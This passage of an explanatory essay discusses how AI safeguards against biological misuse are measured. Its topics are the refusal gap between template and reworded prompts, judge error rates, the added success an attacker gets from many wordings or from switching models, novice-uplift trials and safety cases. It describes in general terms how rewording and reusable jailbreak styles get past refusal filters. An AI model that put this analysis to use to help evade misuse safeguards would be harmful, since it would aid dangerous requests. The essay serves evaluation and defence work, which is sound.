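With one wording per content, the invented example gives 8²/10 = 6.4, and p is about 0.01. If the evaluator adds four more wordings per content and each gets the same result as the first, they learn nothing new about other contents that people might ask about, and the statistic stays at 6.4. Treating the 200 pairs as independent would instead give 40²/50 = 32 and a p-value below one in ten million.

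Resampling gives a confidence interval without a formula. Kaplan's program draws questions at random, with replacement, and keeps all six paraphrases of each question together. It repeats the draw 10,000 times and recalculates the difference each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Grouping by content doesn't account for differences between writers. If five people each word all 40 requests, the test has 40 contents but only five writing styles, so the evaluator should report the gap for each writer separately. If the gap is 5 points for four writers and 60 for the fifth, the average of 16 points describes none of them, and the gap for a sixth writer would be hard to predict.

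### When the judge creates or hides a gap

Logs can show whether a filter blocked a request, but someone still has to judge whether an answer is harmful. If the judge makes different errors on the two forms, the measured gap will be wrong even if everything else in the design is right. If a is the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR its false-alarm rate, the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues gives an expected measured rate of

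TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The table uses invented values to show what can happen.

| Prompts | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 10% | 0.9 | 2% | 10.8% |
| New wordings, more missed answers | 10% | 0.6 | 2% | 7.8% |
| New wordings, more missed answers and a weaker safeguard | 15% | 0.6 | 2% | 10.7% |
| New wordings, more false alarms | 10% | 0.9 | 8% | 16.2% |

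In the second row, the safeguard works as well as it did on the templates but looks 3 points better. In the third, harmful answers are 50% more common than with templates, but the measured rate barely changes. In the last row, the judge alone causes a gap of more than 5 points.

A judge's error rates can change with the style of the answers it grades. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) rewrote 100 model answers in three styles without changing whether people considered them harmful. In one style, the share of harmful answers that HarmBench's judge missed rose from 12% to 36%, while its false alarms fell from 22% to 14%. At a true success rate of 10%, those errors would lower the measured rate from 28.6% to 19.0%. LlamaGuard's miss rate hardly changed, so the size of the effect depends on the judge. The study changed the style of the answers rather than the prompts, but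 a model's answer often takes on the tone of the question.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) found that some judges rely on the apparent format of a task instead of the content of the answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' accuracy was often close to chance and varied with the model tested, the topic and how the prompt had been altered. People in that study labelled only answers that an automatic judge had already flagged, so the judges would probably do better on a full set with many plain refusals. But an attack success rate depends on how judges label the difficult answers.

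Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out when it grades the same questions before and after a change to the model. That is reasonable if the biases stay the same, but a wording test changes the questions, so the evaluator has to check whether they do. As a precaution, the evaluator can show the judge a neutral statement of the request with each response, instead of the wording the model received. People also need to label a sample of responses to each wording, including some that the judge did not flag, to find harmful answers it missed.

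With those labels, the evaluator can correct the measured rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard formula, which in the notation used here is

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the second row of the table, this gives (0.078 − 0.02) / (0.6 − 0.02) = 10%, the true rate. But an evaluator who had checked the judge only on templates would use a TPR of 0.9 and get 6.6%. The correction would then increase the false improvement from 3.0 to 3.4 points.

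Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can happen with real data. In a comparison of two models that included biology exam questions, one judge's TPR minus its FPR was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Applying the same correction to both models can even reverse which one appears better. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's quality separately for each model before trusting a shared correction.

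Checking the judge takes a lot of labelling when the safeguard works well, because harmful responses are rare. If 10% of responses are harmful, people have to label about 400 to find 40 harmful ones, and a TPR of 0.6 estimated from those 40 still has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The evaluator needs that many labels for each form, and in biology the labels have to come from experts. Lee and colleagues' confidence intervals include this uncertainty, which an interval based only on the number of prompts leaves out.

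Sometimes a model judge is too inaccurate to use. Mahato set accuracy standards for three model judges in advance and tested whether they could tell which of two answers contained an added sentence of a specified kind. When the judges scored several qualities at once, they were right 36% to 59% of the time, below the required 90%. Mahato therefore reported which requests the safeguards had stopped and made no claim about whether the delivered answers contained less harmful information.

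## What can a check with new wordings establish, and what can it not?

A check with new wordings tests whether a model refuses reworded requests as often as it refuses template prompts. A large gap between the two refusal rates shows that it does not. If the whole confidence interval for the gap lies beyond the limit the evaluator set in advance, the developer can no longer cite the template score as evidence about realistic requests on the subjects tested.

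A large gap doesn't show what caused it. The filter may depend on triggering cues, the writers may have softened the requests, or the judge may grade calmly worded answers differently. The first problem would require a better filter, but the other two are faults in the test. More refusals of the new wordings would also refute the claim. The template score would then understate how often the system refuses realistic requests, though the scientific vocabulary in natural questions may also make it refuse harmless ones.

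A small gap supports the claim, but only for the kinds of wording and content in the sample. If five people each reword every request and none of their versions shows a meaningful gap, up to 45% of possible writers could still produce wordings that do, even if the five were chosen at random. At that rate, a random group of five would include nobody who produces such wordings about 5% of the time (0.55^5). Adding more writers would lower the 45% limit, but adding more requests wouldn't.

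A test that uses only single questions in English is also weak evidence of how a model will behave in long conversations, in other languages or when users deliberately try to get around a safeguard. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that BioTIER has the same limits and warn that a model with a high refusal rate could still fail in any of these settings.

### Why an average doesn't bound a persistent attacker

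A refusal rate is an average over requests, but someone determined to get an answer can try many wordings and needs only one to work. If a system refuses 95% of requests, and each wording has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 wordings succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

The 64% depends on the attempts being independent, and they probably aren't. A safeguard that recognises a subject well may refuse every wording of it, while one that has missed the subject may answer them all. In each row of this table, the average success rate is 5%:

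| How successes are distributed | Chance that at least one of 20 wordings succeeds |
|---|---|
| One request in 20 always succeeds, the rest never do | 5% |
| One request in 10 has a 50% chance per wording, the rest have none | 10% |
| Half the requests have a 10% chance per wording, the rest have none | 44% |
| Every request has a 5% chance per wording | 64% |
| For every request, exactly one of the 20 wordings succeeds | 100% |

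An average harmful-answer rate of 5% is consistent with anywhere from 5% to 100% of requests having at least one wording that gets a harmful answer. An evaluator who tests several wordings of each request can narrow this range by also reporting how many requests received at least one harmful answer. If 40 requests are tested in five wordings each and produce ten harmful answers in total, the average is 5% whether those answers come from ten different requests or from only two.

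Attackers also learn from refusals. If the chance of success starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 96%. A fixed list of wordings can't measure this effect, because the later prompts don't depend on the earlier answers. Suspending accounts lowers the chance of success. An attacker who loses access after five attempts, each with an independent 5% chance, has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once.

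An attacker can also take the same question to another company's model, which Marshall and colleagues call "model shopping". Their data suggest that the four models SecureBio retested in July tend to refuse the same hazardous questions. If the models had refused independently of each other, about 75% of the questions would have received an answer from at least one model. The actual figure was around 60%, and including Opus 4.8 did not raise it. The comparison is rough because the 60% counts what each model did in most of its ten runs.

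Switching models helped even less when the attacker started with a permissive one. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered nearly all the hazardous questions, and adding five more models produced answers to only nine more. A developer's check of its own safeguards can't show what someone could get elsewhere.

### From an answer to actual harm

An answered request can lead to harm only if the answer is correct, the user understands it, and the work succeeds. Marshall and colleagues describe BioTIER's results as an upper bound on access to information, not a measure of the help a response would give. The bound applies only to people who ask roughly as BioTIER's writers did, since someone who rewords a refused question may get more information.

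Two studies from 2026 measured what novices could do with models from around mid-2025, with quite different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several language models and the internet, while others had only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or by a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Novices with models scored higher than experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had also attempted.

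The only problem set on which models did not help novices was a virology task for which every participant received the key scientific paper. Novices with models scored 0.534, and those without scored 0.582. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed most of the models' advantage, because nobody had to find it. If so, a model that answers a hazardous question adds little when the user already has a good source.

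Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly reduced dangerous use. That conclusion is too strong, because participants may have met refusals without mentioning them, and some of the problems came from general science tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, which models would usually have been wrong to refuse. The result shows that safeguards rarely hindered this kind of work, but not how they would affect plainly dangerous requests.

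The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted five tasks that together resembled a virology workflow. Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so a provider filter can't explain the lack of benefit.

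The models may still have helped people in the trial. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group, and they got further through most of the intermediate steps. A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was also too small, because Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. The observed rates were much lower, which left only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

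As with a wording gap, a non-significant result is evidence of safety only if it rules out an effect large enough to matter. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of such an effect. The trial is reassuring by that standard, since its interval ends at 2.62. But it can't exclude a doubling of success, which could also matter if the harm were severe enough.

Newer models may change the result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports on a SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. The models often gave wrong advice, including some consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They also performed much worse than newer models on low-quality prompts.

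A novice's vague question might pass a filter that stops a precise one, but an older model might then give a poor answer. In that case, the difference in refusal rates between the two wordings would overstate the difference in useful help. As models get better at understanding vague questions, the accidental protection from poor answers will weaken, even if refusal rates stay the same.

Greater success in a laboratory would still not measure harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold benefit in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That association rests on their judgement, because nobody can test it in a trial.

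### Where the result enters a safety case

A developer needs an explicit argument to connect refusals with risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one concerns novices with less than $30,000 who might use an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm.

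Experts assemble a set of harmful requests that represents what someone trying to misuse the model would need to ask. A red team tries to get the model to answer them despite its safeguards, and the developer records how many requests each member gets fulfilled over time. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards), so a polite but useless answer scores low.

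The developer converts the red team's time into a delay for the attacker. Let Q be the number of requests per day that someone would make of an unrestricted model, and E(r) the total time needed to get around the safeguards for r requests. If p(t) is the chance of causing the harm after t days of work, then

p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

The attacker makes the same progress, but more slowly. Suppose someone needs answers to 200 requests and would make 10 a day, so the work would take 20 days with an unrestricted model. Suppose also that a new wording takes two minutes to write and has a 5% chance of success. On average, the attacker needs 20 wordings, or 40 minutes, for each answer. If the attacker has to start over with each request, the 200 answers take 133 extra hours, or about 17 eight-hour days, so the work takes about 37 days instead of 20.

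But if the first success reveals a style of wording that works for every other request, the safeguards add 40 minutes plus two minutes for each of the remaining 199 requests, or about seven hours in total. A static test of many wordings could produce a 95% refusal rate whether or not a successful style works on other requests. To distinguish the two cases, an evaluator would have to try the same styles across many requests and check whether those that succeed on one also succeed on others.

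The last step estimates risk. If a is the expected number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one and f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to keep trying, the expected annual damage is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant from the estimated risk with it, and compares the difference with the acceptable level. Safeguards reduce the estimate mainly because some would-be attackers give up. If 40% of them would persist for 20 days but only 15% for 37, adding 17 days to a 20-day task cuts the share who persist long enough by more than half, while adding one day would hardly change it.

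A wording check is most relevant to the claim that the requests are representative. The example supports this claim only with expert assessment. A small gap would add some data by showing that the safeguards' decisions on these subjects don't depend much on the experts' phrasing, but it wouldn't show that the experts chose the right subjects.

The red team can reword, split or extend the requests freely, so the original phrasing matters less in red teaming than in a fixed benchmark. A small gap therefore can't replace the red team's curve. A large gap is more useful, because it means the curve will probably rise quickly. If ordinary rewording defeats the safeguards, there is little reason to pay experts to find the same weakness before the developer fixes it.

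Wording checks could also help justify surrogate tasks. Clymer and colleagues allow a developer to use safer requests when showing the real ones to a red team would be too risky, but the developer has to defend the substitution. They suggest demonstrating that the safeguards were trained to refuse both kinds equally thoroughly. A more direct test would put both kinds into the same new wordings and compare refusal rates. Clymer and colleagues also want developers to hide the requests from the team that builds the safeguards, and the new wordings should be hidden from that team too.

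The red team keeps testing after release, because a larger group of users may find weaknesses that its earlier tests missed. The developer commits to correcting a dangerous deployment within a month by improving the safeguards or restricting access. To see whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that gets unrestricted answers to any question. In their example, risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level.

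Those three months come from illustrative numbers. Clymer and colleagues call their risk estimate a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and admit that some of its assumptions are false, though they argue that a developer can choose cautious versions of them. The approach also works poorly when someone could cause great harm quickly or with only a few answers, because the developer would have no time to respond. A low average failure rate is therefore weak evidence of safety against such threats.

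### What GovAI wants developers to report

A safety case from one company is hard to compare with another's. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a June 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes seven recommendations under four principles:

| Principle | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Comparability (recommendations 1–2) | Report results on shared benchmarks by category of biological risk, with false-positive rates on harmless prompts. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do. |
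| Deployment (3) | Report on each major configuration of a model, not once per model. |
| Change over time (4–5) | State how safeguards will strengthen as the model's ability to help with misuse grows, and how new findings lead to reassessment. |
| Legitimate science (6–7) | Give vetted researchers access as models become more useful to science, and add other oversight wherever model-level restrictions are relaxed. |

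These recommendations address several problems that a single refusal rate conceals. Breaking results down by risk category could expose a theme like the one that BioTIER's best models missed. Reporting each configuration separately would distinguish a model behind a provider filter from the same model without it, which mattered in the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. Evaluating how a model performs after someone has bypassed its safeguards also covers more than refusal.

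With little extra work, developers could report results separately for the template and natural versions of the same shared questions, which would show readers the transfer gap for each product. Readers would still need the red-team results, because a company could close the gap on the shared questions without making its product harder to attack.

GovAI says its recommendations aren't a complete way to judge whether safeguards are adequate, because today's evaluations mostly cover the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a framework that would combine all three into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. These levels would be easy to read, but like an average, they could hide a weak component, so evaluators would also have to report the separate results.

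### What each kind of test can't replace

The best argument for a fixed, shared benchmark is that when the prompts and scoring stay the same, a lower refusal rate after an update suggests that the system has changed. The developer can then find the prompts that it no longer refuses. Comparing two companies' products also requires the same questions. A benchmark is practical to run on every release, and the harmless half of its prompts shows whether a stricter filter is blocking legitimate science. New wordings make the benchmark more representative, but an evaluator should add them to the old prompts rather than replace them, so that results remain comparable with earlier ones.

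A fixed list of attacks can set a minimum standard too. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, tests safeguards against a designated set of readily accessible jailbreaks, and several frontier models don't yet meet its standard. A failure is informative because anyone could find these attacks, but a pass doesn't show that the safeguards would stop other attacks.

Adaptive expert testing is the right method for finding new attacks, because experts can follow up a partial success, drop an approach that fails and look for weaknesses that no benchmark covers. A successful attack proves that the safeguard can fail, but if a red team finds nothing, that shows only that these testers didn't succeed in the time they had. Reports of such a result should therefore include the testers' skills, the access they had and the hours they spent.

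Red-team results are a poor basis for ranking products, because a weak team can make a weak safeguard look strong. Vaccaro and colleagues add that these exercises usually end once harmful content appears, and that reports rarely compare this content with what the same person could have found by ordinary search. A developer therefore can't infer from an expert's success how much a novice would gain.

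Human studies can answer that question. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone and the two together. Zhang and colleagues' results show why the model-alone condition is useful. On most of the problem sets where models were also scored alone, the best model outperformed novices who had models to help them. The novices' results therefore understate what the models could already do, and people may get more out of the models with practice.

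But human studies are slow. Luca Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial and co-wrote the GovAI report, explains the difficulty in a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. It also covered only one threat, a novice trying to learn laboratory work. Studying experts who are working on something new would require a different and much harder study. And because the trial switched the safety classifiers off, developers can't use it to find out which requests their filters would miss.

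Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether benchmarks still predict what people can do, and using benchmarks for the models released in between. He wouldn't rely on trials alone, because they could underestimate the danger if participants use the models less skilfully than people will later.

The plan also assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release if a later trial finds more danger than expected. A developer can't do this for a model whose weights anyone can download, so the case that such a model is safe has to depend much more on tests done before release.
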